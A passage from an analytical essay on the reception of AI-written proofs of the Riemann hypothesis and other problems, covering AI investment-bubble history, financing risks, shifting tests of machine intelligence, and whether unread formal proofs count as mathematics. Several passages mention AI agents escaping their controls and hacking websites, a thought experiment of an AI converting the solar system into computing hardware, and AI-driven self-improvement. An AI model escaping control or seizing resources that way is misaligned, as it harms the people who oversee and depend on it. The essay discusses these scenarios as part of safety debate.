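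Most of the factual premises are correct. Famous problems carry prestige, and few buyers of office software can judge a result in number theory. There is also very little market for the theorems. The New York Times described the Navier–Stokes problem as having no clear practical value, and Newport wrote that few markets are smaller or less lucrative than academic mathematics. But the companies have a motive besides publicity. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Quanta Magazine that businesses see the combination of machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. Related skills can also have practical uses. In July, for example, Anthropic published two results on breaking codes.

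Mathematics is easy to check, which counts against dismissing AI-written proofs as advertising. A company with a weak product would prefer to make claims that nobody can test, whereas publishing a Lean proof lets any rival or critic check it and expose its flaws.

A motive for publicity can explain why a company chose a famous problem and when it announced the answer, but it doesn't make the result less significant. The American government sent astronauts to the Moon largely to impress the world, and they still landed there. Anthropic completed its share sale on Wednesday 18 November, and Alpöge announced the Riemann proof that Friday, too late to help sell those shares. Several earlier results did come before the sale, though, and the company still had a share price to support.

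Newport's version of the argument is better because it doesn't play down the achievement. He compares OpenAI to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Companies show their systems doing what they do best, mathematics and programming, so people who extrapolate from these demonstrations will overestimate the systems' other abilities. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be astonishing if AI systems were weak at everything, but no great surprise if they were strong at all tasks or only at checkable ones. The proof therefore all but rules out general weakness, but it does little to show how strong the systems are at tasks that are hard to check.

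Newport adds that if OpenAI had a model that was brilliant in some more general way, it would show off work that earns or saves its customers a great deal of money. Landymore reports that businesses have readily paid for AI that writes code, but programs can check code, so those sales are consistent with Newport's argument. Large and lasting revenue from work that no program can check would refute it.

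## The view that the abilities are real and the investment may still fail

Many people who accept AI's abilities still expect its investors to lose money. In a single summary, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, notes that the abilities of the leading models have kept growing and calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

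The economist Paul Krugman had made the general argument a year before. *Technology Bubbles* (Krugman, 2025) describes Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. Enthusiasts were right that railways would transform society, but the companies that built them disappointed their shareholders, and some went bust.

Part of the reason is that competition passes most of the gains on to customers. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, reports that the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating companies in the United States kept 3.7% of the value of their ideas between 1948 and 2001. If AI companies keep the same share, they will have to create about $2.7 trillion of value a year for every $100 billion they keep. But the 3.7% is an average over half a century, and some innovators kept far more.

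### Britain's railways

Britain had railway manias in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the first, in the mid-1830s, as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Share prices fell at first, but then the lines opened and filled with passengers. That success helped persuade people to invest in the next boom, which was about twice as large.

In 1846, Parliament authorised 4,538 miles of new railway line, though companies never built all of it. Railway spending peaked the next year at £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. The investors included Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. According to Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, investors were implicitly counting on railway revenue to rise from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by about 1850, which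 would have been more than a tenth of everything the country produced. By 1852 revenue had reached only £15 million.

Odlyzko compares this to a business plan that needs at least 150,000 fans in a ballpark with 50,000 seats. He argues that investors could have spotted the problem with ordinary arithmetic, because promoters in the 1830s had forecast demand quite accurately from existing road and canal traffic.

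The East Anglian Railway was one of the worst cases. The figures come from Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*:

| East Anglian Railway | Promised in 1845 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 87 miles | 68 miles |
| Cost per mile | £8,786 | £18,342 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £1,070 | £687 (in 1855) |
| Yearly revenue as a share of cost | 12% | 4% |

Promoters across the railway industry promised £10 of yearly revenue for every £100 spent on construction. The new lines mostly brought in between £2.50 and £5, and the companies still had to pay for coal and staff out of that. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

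People at the time blamed the railway losses on fraud, above all by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who had cheated his own shareholders. Odlyzko thinks fraud only hid the losses for a while. Profits also collapsed at honest, well-run companies, because they too had built branches that cost too much and carried too little traffic. So an AI crash could happen even if every company's accounts were honest.

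The public still had the railways after the investors lost their money. Mileage in service had almost tripled by 1851. In 1855 The Economist praised the railways as engineering but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures". Revenue reached £109 million in 1905, far above what the investors of the 1840s had hoped for. Those investors were right about the technology but expected the revenue decades too early, and that error was enough to ruin them. At an interest rate of 5%, a pound due in sixty years is worth about five pence today.

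### Fibre-optic cable and dot-coms

In 1996 Congress opened American telephone markets to competition, and new companies rushed to lay fibre-optic cable between cities. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but their plans relied on a popular belief that it was doubling about every three months. At the yearly rate, traffic would grow 16-fold in four years, compared with about 65,000-fold at the rate they assumed.

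Demand for the network as a whole grew even less, because the internet used only a tenth of the network's capacity at the end of 1997. Odlyzko calculates in *What caused the telecom crash* that total demand rose about fourfold by the end of 2001. Over the same period, companies increased the total miles of fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry a hundred times as much, so capacity rose about 500-fold.

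In 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that almost all the fiber-optic cable sat unused. According to *Beyond the Turmoil* (Gerena), a fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002. The long-distance networks had cost around $100 billion to build, but investors lost far more because they had also bid up the shares. In *The Great Telecom Implosion*, Starr (2002) counted about $2 trillion in lost stock-market value, 23 bankruptcies and half a million lost jobs. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers the money to buy their products, so the collapse spread to them too.

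The solid dot-com companies of the same years are more instructive than the better-remembered failures such as Pets.com. The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble would be a much more worrisome event than many people think* follows seven of the most valuable companies of the boom, among them Microsoft, Intel and Cisco. Shareholders in the seven together lost 60% over the next ten years. Most of the world went on using Microsoft's software throughout, but its investors had paid too much for their shares.

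Users got cheap connections and, as Starr acknowledges, a much faster rollout of broadband. It is less clear how much of the idle cable they eventually used. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* credits it with carrying Netflix and Zoom. But a contributor to a network engineers' discussion, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, had gathered that much of the fibre from around 2000 never went into service because better fibre became available. An asset that can physically last for decades may still become obsolete before anyone needs it.

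### Perez on why new technologies bring manias

The economist Carlota Perez thinks such manias are a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she counts five revolutions since the 1770s, from mechanised cotton mills to computers. Each begins when established industries run short of profitable investments. Investors rush to fund the few new firms with spectacular returns, and pay for far more infrastructure than customers yet need. Share prices stop reflecting profits, and a crash follows. Governments then write new rules, industrial companies take over the lead from financiers, and the technology spreads through the economy using the cheap infrastructure left over from the boom.

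On this account the waste serves a purpose, because cautious lenders would not have paid for so much capacity so early. Historians of bubbles doubt this. William Quinn told Harford that Britain still suffers from the badly designed rail network its railway mania produced, whereas much of Europe planned its railways centrally.

A more basic objection is that Perez has five cases and dated them all with hindsight. The profitable mania of the 1830s fits her theory awkwardly. AI fits worse, because Perez has described it as part of the computer revolution, whose great mania she dates to the 1990s, which leaves the present boom unexplained. If AI counts as a sixth revolution instead, the boom has come when the theory would predict. The theory is not much use for forecasting if it can accommodate AI either way.

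In *Valuing AI* (2026), the investor Jeremy Grantham uses a much larger sample of over 300 episodes in which an asset's price rose two standard deviations above its long-run trend. He says the American stock market is in such an episode and expects it to fall back. But the sample includes every kind of asset, so we can't learn much from it about new technologies in particular.

### The sums in 2026

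The four largest cloud companies planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investors' memo. Apollo (2026), an investment firm that finances such projects, published a projection of $925 billion for AI worldwide in 2026 and a running total of $5.6 trillion by 2030. The projection comes from a model that the consultancy McKinsey built in August 2025.

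Robert Bittencourt of Apollo has estimated what customers would have to pay to support the construction of data centres, whose capacity he measures by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $7 billion a year to operate, including depreciation, the yearly loss in the equipment's value. The cloud company, the model's developer and the seller of the finished application each need a profit on top, so he thinks end users must pay about $20 billion a year for each gigawatt. With roughly 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028, they would have to pay between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion a year. In March, Apollo (2026) had given the same range, but for 2030.

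Bittencourt thinks the target is achievable if revenue grows 2.3- to 2.6-fold in each of the next two years. Those multiples imply current revenue of just under $300 billion a year. Apollo's figure for 2025 was $50 billion, though the two figures may not measure the same things.

Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, is gloomier. He estimates that AI will need nearly $780 billion of revenue in 2030 to cover its costs and satisfy investors, but will bring in only $660 billion (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*). Investors would then earn about 4% a year, roughly what they could get from safe government bonds.

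These forecasts disagree so widely that no single one deserves much trust. Zandi's requirement is about half of Apollo's or less, probably because Apollo adds a profit at every layer of the industry. That difference is far larger than the shortfall Zandi predicts. The Swiss bank UBS expects revenue of more than $3.1 trillion by 2030, after six years of growth at 30%. That implies a starting figure of about $640 billion, so UBS must be counting a great deal that Apollo leaves out.

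The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports this figure and the Bank's estimate that the same companies owe or have promised over $4 trillion. That total includes leases, guarantees and agreements to buy equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Many of these commitments do not appear on the companies' balance sheets. Typically, a separate company borrows to build a data centre, and a cloud company agrees to rent it or guarantee the loan. Lenders therefore struggle to see how much a borrower might eventually have to pay.

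The Bank of England worries that losses on AI shares could hurt people with no stake in AI. If the shares fell sharply, investors who had bought them with borrowed money might have to sell other assets to repay it, including government bonds, and so push up borrowing costs for everyone else. Quinn takes some comfort from the 1840s, when banks stayed away from the railway bubble and its collapse did limited damage to the wider economy. AI companies' reliance on debt makes that comparison less reassuring. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank already expected outside investors to supply about half the money for AI infrastructure, mostly as loans.

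Some lenders have become nervous. *The Big Problem With AI* (Baker, 2026) reports that by late October the debt of CoreWeave, a neocloud that rents out Nvidia's chips, yielded over 16%, and Oracle's nearly 9%. A company that borrows $10 billion at 16% owes $1.6 billion a year in interest alone. In Minsky's terms, such a borrower can move from speculative towards Ponzi finance merely because its old loans fall due.

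In September the research firm Capital Economics became one of the few forecasters to put a date on a crash. Its "best guess", according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*, is that the AI bubble will begin to burst in 2027. This is at least the kind of prediction Fama asks for, because it can turn out wrong.

### Why chips are worse than track

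About 60% of spending on AI infrastructure goes on chips and other computing hardware, according to the economist Michael Roberts. That would be $555 billion of the $925 billion projected for 2026. The hardware's owners lose $111 billion of value a year if it stays useful for five years, and $185 billion a year if it lasts three.

A railway company that built too early could cut its dividend and wait for customers, because its route would still be there when they came. The owner of a data centre can't wait like that, because chips bought in 2026 will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, even if they have sat idle. A delay in demand that would have been painful for a railway can therefore wipe out most of the investment in a data centre. Lenders also lose more, because a creditor who seizes three-year-old chips from a bankrupt company gets much less than one who seizes a railway line.

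A crash would also leave users with less. The buildings, power connections and trained models would survive, but someone would have to keep buying new chips. Chip obsolescence is less of a worry for people who buy AI services, because it usually means that newer chips do the same work for less money.

### Slow diffusion as the weak link

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why demand might arrive late even if AI systems are very capable. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word isn't meant to belittle AI. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. Invention can be very fast while adoption is slow, because organisations have to change how they work, and in fields such as medicine they rightly want evidence of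 safety first.

People who hold this view mainly cite the electrification of factories as a precedent. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations opened, once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A similar delay for AI would span about eight generations of chips, if each generation lasts five years.

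In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that no single level of ability would set off sudden economic effects. So they could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without changing their economic forecast much. They don't predict a crash, and slow diffusion is bad only for investors who paid prices that assumed AI would spread quickly.

Zandi gives slow integration as one reason for the shortfall he describes, along with price competition and the short life of chips. An economist quoted in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (Ma, 2026) thinks the slow payoff will make firms more reluctant to pay for AI. Baker adds that people are adopting AI quickly, but overwhelmingly in cheap or free versions. His example is Meta's free Muse app, which drew almost 11 million downloads in 40 days.

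The comparison with electricity may still be too pessimistic. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories, whereas an office worker can start using a model in an afternoon. Revenue that more than doubles each year would also be very fast growth compared with electrification. But a firm can buy a subscription long before it reorganises any work around the model, and the revenue figures don't distinguish firms that have reorganised from firms that haven't.

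### Warnings from inside the industry

Several people who run AI companies have said much the same as the investment sceptics. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited and that someone would lose "a phenomenal amount of money", though he expected the economy to gain overall. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the BBC that November that the boom was partly irrational and that no company would be unaffected if it ended. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the boom an industrial bubble, which he considers less harmful than a financial one because useful inventions remain. In October 2026, the chief executives of the chip makers Broadcom and Intel warned that people were treating growth as proof of a business model, according to TradeIdea's *The AI Boom Runs on Unproven ROI* (2026).

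None of them concluded that their own company should stop. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained why in September 2025, saying that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk. That may be sensible for one company, but if all its rivals reason the same way, the industry builds several times what customers need, and anyone who owns shares in every competitor pays for all the surplus. The fibre companies overbuilt in this way, and an industry insider told Starr that their business plans "all looked alike".

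### The case that the spending is justified

Defenders of the spending reply that the required revenue should be compared with what the world pays for labour, rather than what it spends on information technology. In Apollo's comparison, $2 trillion is about 3% of the $58 trillion the world pays for labour, but over a third of the $5.5 trillion it spends on information technology. This is a good answer to the question Odlyzko wishes railway investors had asked, but only if AI does a meaningful share of paid work and AI companies can charge for it. If AI competes for existing software budgets instead, it would have to replace much of what firms already buy.

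They also point out that customers are using the capacity. Cloud companies describe demand as "significantly ahead of supply", according to the investment firm Activant Capital, and *The Growing Compute Shortage* (Bittencourt, 2026) treats scarce computing power as an industry-wide problem. This is the biggest difference from 2001, when nearly all the fibre was unused. A shortage also lets companies earn money from older chips for longer, which weakens the argument about obsolescence. But heavy use doesn't prove that customers will pay the full cost, because some of the chips serve free products or train new models, and investors pay for that.

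The third part of the case is about the falling cost of each task. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheap power. Huxiu's *AI需求瓶颈的解决之道* (2026), a Chinese commentary, applies the idea to AI and compares it with Henry Ford's assembly line, which turned the car from a luxury into a household necessity.

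Cheaper tasks raise revenue only if usage grows faster than prices fall. If the price drops to a tenth, customers must buy more than ten times as much for revenue to rise. Ford's customers responded on that scale. When fibre companies' price for the link from Los Angeles to New York fell to about a ninth in two years, traffic grew far less than ninefold.

The Huxiu commentary also concedes that cheaper tasks don't solve a problem it considers more serious. If AI replaces well-paid office workers, they will have less money to spend on what AI produces. The commentary proposes expanding credit until incomes catch up, which would mean still more borrowing.

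## The view that the proofs settle the question of capability

Investors can lose money on a technology that works. Some commentators think the proofs have at least settled whether AI works, because AI has now done what sceptics long ago said would convince them.

Aaronson (2026) made this case in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, a week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. He recalls that around 2006, he and his colleagues in computer science used to tell people who feared an AI takeover that there would be warning signs first, and that a dangerous AI would not emerge overnight from a hacker's basement. They said that AI agents would escape their controls and hack websites, and that AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. They said the time to panic would be when these things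 happened.

Aaronson says that if he had seen the news of September 2026 twenty years earlier, he would have agreed that it looked like the start of a "singularity", meaning AI progress that runs away from human control, so he thinks he has to agree now. He accuses others of playing a "shell game". Whenever AI does something dramatic, they say that nobody ever denied it could, and that they will take notice when it does the next thing. Aaronson admits that he did deny it, and that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

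His confession carries some weight because he set the test himself and admits that the result went against him. But he reconstructs the test from memory and names no colleague who wrote it down at the time. The test also covers more than ability. Someone can accept that AI proves great theorems without panicking, since a theorem is poor evidence of what an AI system would do if nobody could stop it.

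### Whether anyone named the Riemann hypothesis in advance

After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky said in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints that, over three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other mathematical result as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. A company that attempts thousands of open problems will solve some that happen to suit its system, and can then announce only those. A sceptic could reasonably suspect such selection in the earlier results, but hardly in the case of a problem that people had singled out years before.

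Written examples are scarcer than Yudkowsky suggests. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes about the dangers of AI, gives one clear case in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). He quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the hypothesis. Häggström also remembered the blogger Scott Alexander using the same example in 2019, but he looked it up and found that Alexander had written about P versus NP.

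The Riemann hypothesis has an older role in writing on AI safety. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, which may have come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which people ask an AI to prove the hypothesis and it turns the solar system into computing hardware. The proof in that story is a harmless-sounding task that goes wrong, so the story isn't an example of the hypothesis being a warning sign.

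Yudkowsky's point about selection holds in a weaker form. If P versus NP had been solved first, someone would now be calling that the early warning sign. But only a handful of problems were famous enough to serve as one, so there was little room to choose a favourable example afterwards.

Some people reply that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than mathematicians thought. Alpöge himself expects others to simplify the proof massively. Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky, accepts the objection and finds it alarming. If people misjudged the difficulty of this problem, he argues, they may also have misjudged how hard it is to find far more efficient ways of building AI. That is a good answer to anyone who takes comfort from the objection. But if the problem was easier than it looked, solving it took less ability than people assumed when they chose it as a warning sign.

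Yudkowsky's larger conclusion, that the same methods will improve AI itself, depends on AI research being partly testable. When a program can score attempts at a task, developers can have a model try it millions of times and adjust the model towards the attempts that scored well, without waiting for a human judge. Lean can score proofs this way, and a new training method can be scored by, for example, how much computing power it needs to reach a given accuracy. An AI that found training methods with better scores would help build a better AI, which could improve the methods again.

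Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, when weapons need about 90%. Nobody can make a bomb from it yet, but the same production line may be able to go on enriching it. The comparison assumes that the process that brought AI this far can take it the rest of the way. That is less clear for AI research, because a full test of a new training method can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and somebody has to decide which tests are worth running. Häggström expects AI to be good enough at AI research within months to start a spiral of self-improvement, so others will soon be able to check his prediction. Yudkowsky gives no date, and neither prediction covers work that no program can score.

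### What forecasters expected

As late as July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of future events, put the resolution of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Just before the proof, they put it around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many users rarely update their forecasts, and he thinks the true expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though not close to 2026. According to Häggström, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050 only about a month before the proof. UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?* reports that, after the announcement, Tao said it would take time to digest the proof.

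Forecasters did better over short periods. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by the users clearthis and Caracoa, covered the period before July 2025, and the community correctly gave it a 1% chance. On a question from the user isinlor (2020), forecasters on the site gave a 38% chance in November 2025 that the next Millennium problem would be solved by AI. OpenAI's model solved it ten months later.

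Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) set a stricter test, requiring the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. In June 2026 the median answer was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. Even with that median, their combined forecast gave a 26.5% chance of success before 2030, so one early success doesn't prove that the forecasters reasoned badly.

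AI models were no better than people at predicting AI progress. In an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted, Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz points out that Claude's biggest mistake was to ignore the question itself as evidence, since someone who asks about the next 40 days may already know something.

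In September 2025 the vice chancellor of Mid Sweden University asked Häggström whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) recalls in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* that he picked AI but gave no date. A commenter on Aaronson's blog had bet another reader, apparently for a penny, that someone would resolve the hypothesis by the end of 2027.

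The speed of the final work explains part of the error. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, which may well have been true. The timeline in Alpöge's letter begins with an OpenAI result of 6 October and ends with the full proof on 16 November, under six weeks later. Nobody forecasting in August could have known about the OpenAI result.

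The record is a good reason to distrust confident statements about what AI won't do soon, but it doesn't make the boldest forecast the best one. Within about a week of the proof, the implied chance on a real-money prediction market that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low and the odds for 2029 and later are still too low.

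### The AI effect

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet its author made with Michael Vassar years before the Riemann proof, when GPT-4 was among the best models. He argued that once machines could beat people at mathematics, no other basic barrier would remain. Several models reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Vassar had already asked him by email how winning such bets could get people to change their minds.

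Earlier achievements in AI often failed to settle the question. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in AI research: once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as evidence of intelligence. Writers now call this the AI effect. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, but people came to see them as ordinary software once they worked. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the best-known formulation, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, though he later said that he had been talking about intelligence. By his definition, no machine could qualify as intelligent, because anything it did would stop counting.

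AI enthusiasts set many of the tests of machine intelligence. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both predictions came true decades late. The delay gave people a reason to doubt later promises, but the predictions also made chess and mathematics recognised tests long before machines were good at either.

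Deep Blue passed the chess test in 1997. Critics dismissed the victory as brute force, and they had a decent argument. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules its engineers had tuned by hand. Anyone who understood the machine could see why it won and why it would be useless at anything else.

In November, Marcus likened the Riemann result to Deep Blue's "brute force", although nobody can give a comparable account of how a language model finds a proof. Scale mattered, but Alpöge's letter describes Claude choosing an unexpected construction that he thought would astonish other mathematicians. Marcus also wrote that, so far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques. The letter he links to describes simple new ideas from Fourier analysis, the study of how to build functions out of waves.

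### What sceptics said before and after

Sceptics move the goalposts if they replace a stated test with a harder one once AI has passed it. This charge is easy to make against sceptics as a group, but different sceptics may set different tests, so the charge holds only if the same person set both.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter set a test in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that no program that played only chess would ever beat everyone, and that any program that could do so would have general intelligence and might sometimes be bored with chess. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, he told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He compared the machine to an aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings. He changed the test, but he said openly that he had been wrong about chess. In 2023 he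 said that recent language models were making some of his core beliefs about minds and machines collapse.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made his doubts much easier to check. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of an AI company, that AI would not be writing papers as good as the year's best by 2030. Besiroglu (2025) sets out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance and may use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt judges the result, which leaves some room for argument.

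Litt gave odds of three to one. Four months later, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). He listed obstacles such as long-term planning and unclear rewards, but allowed that researchers might soon overcome them. In February 2026, three months before the first of that year's famous proofs, he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026).

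Those proofs might not win Besiroglu the bet. Alpöge guided Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and Aaronson estimates that the computing for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost $15 million or more, at least 150 times the bet's limit. Anyone who cited either proof would have to address the bet's terms, which both bettors accepted before they knew what AI would do.

Häggström notes that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus was wrong to scold the employee, but his doubt about AI's wider ability is consistent. He had expressed it before the proofs, in his 2024 prediction about formal checking and by publishing Newport's streetlight comparison in May.

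Marcus hasn't said what result would change his mind this time. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who observed that proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a company's tax. Either task would make a good test if Marcus added a date and an acceptable error rate.

Marcus has set such tests before. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. They included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check. Anthropic's system has since done the latter for Fermat's Last Theorem. One proof doesn't establish that it could handle arbitrary proofs, but Marcus will probably lose on that item.

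### When changing the test is fair

A passed test can show that the test was poor. Suppose a sceptic wants to know whether a system has some general ability $G$. What passing should do to the odds depends on how likely a system without $G$ was to pass anyway:

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } G \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

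Suppose the sceptic starts with a 10% belief that the system has $G$, and thinks a system with $G$ would pass 80% of the time and one without it only 2% of the time. A pass should then raise the belief to about 82%. But if narrow systems turn out to pass half the time, a pass should raise it only to about 15%. People learned from Deep Blue that they had greatly underestimated how likely a narrow system was to succeed at chess, so they were right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

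Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, replaced chess as a test of what computers could do, but it was no better a test. Shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut predicted that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat the best Go players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and, like Deep Blue, could play only one game.

In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, by searching through equations. EQP could do little else, so proving one open conjecture was already a poor test of general ability. The results of 2026 are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because general-purpose language models produced proofs in many unrelated fields.

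Aaronson's rule against taking anything back is too strict, since it would have obliged Hofstadter to declare in 1997 that Deep Blue was generally intelligent. But once a machine has done a task, nobody can fairly deny that it did. Deep Blue could play chess, and a sceptic who said that AI would never prove a great theorem should concede the point.

Mathematicians who compare AI-written proofs to Deep Blue often mean that the proofs settle the question of capability. Tristan Buckmaster called September's fluid-flow results a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026) he returned to the comparison to argue that the profession must protect its graduate students and young researchers. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people think it has solved chess and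 Go. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) instead compares the proof to AlphaGo's Move 37, a move against Lee that experts first took for a mistake. He thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. These views are compatible with Marcus's use of the Deep Blue comparison, because chess programs overtook every human player and still couldn't do anything else.

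Some critics dismiss the proofs as useless, which does not address how capable AI is. Aaronson concedes that he knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, though he expects that people who understood the ideas would find some. A theorem can be extremely hard to prove even if no one ever finds a use for it.

A change of test is fair when the sceptic gives the reason for it before the next result arrives and states what would count instead. The mathematician David Bessis met the first condition in April 2026, a month before the unit distance result, when he argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) that AI could destroy the profession's system of rewards while barely affecting mathematics itself. He opened with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is understanding rather than theorems alone. Whether or not that view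 is right, neither Thurston, who died in 2012, nor Bessis was trying to explain away the Riemann proof.

Changing the test is evasion when the new demand appears only after AI has met the old one, or when it is so vague that no result could satisfy it. Häggström met an example within a week of the Riemann announcement, when a fellow researcher told him that AI is incapable of real creativity, and that this is why it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. It is reasonable to expect mathematicians to pose good questions, and someone who had asked this of AI in October would deserve an answer. But almost every mathematician in history would fail a test that required a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis, including many whose creativity nobody doubts.

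## The view that a correct proof nobody understands is not mathematical progress

Some mathematicians and philosophers accept that the AI-written proofs are correct but see little value in them. They think mathematics exists to help people understand things, so a proof that nobody understands doesn't serve its main purpose. They could hold this view however capable they thought the AI systems were.

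### What counts as a proof

De Toffoli and Duede make the most careful version of the argument in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026). They begin with the idea that a mathematician who has followed a proof has her own reasons to believe the theorem and does not have to trust the person who wrote it. They argue that a proof can provide such reasons only if people can share and understand it. For most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and other mathematicians could then learn those ideas and build on them.

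Ordinary proofs succeed despite their gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation is that a mathematician could, in principle, expand any good proof into a formal one. On this account, the formal proof is the ideal and the readable proof is a convenient abbreviation of it. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to adopt a new ideal that values intelligibility for its own sake.

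The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Reading its 17 million lines of Lean at one line a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 142 years. Anyone who hasn't read it has to trust the software. Even a reader who finished might know that every step is valid without understanding why the theorem is true.

De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians routinely trust one another about work outside their own fields. They care most that anyone could, in principle, check that work. But anyone could in principle read the Lean code too, so on this point the two kinds of proof differ mainly in how long they would take to check.

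The definition doesn't match how mathematicians have used the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede themselves write that "AI is proving a lot of important mathematical conjectures" and that OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians also call the human-written argument for the classification of finite simple groups a proof, though it ran to something like 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers and hardly anyone has ever understood all of it.

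There is some truth in the definition, though. Shinichi Mochizuki released a proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, in 2012. It was not generally accepted for years, largely because other number theorists couldn't follow it, and two who tried reported a serious gap. Understanding a proof mattered so much because reading it was the only way to check it, but a proof can now be shown to be correct beyond reasonable doubt before anyone has read it.

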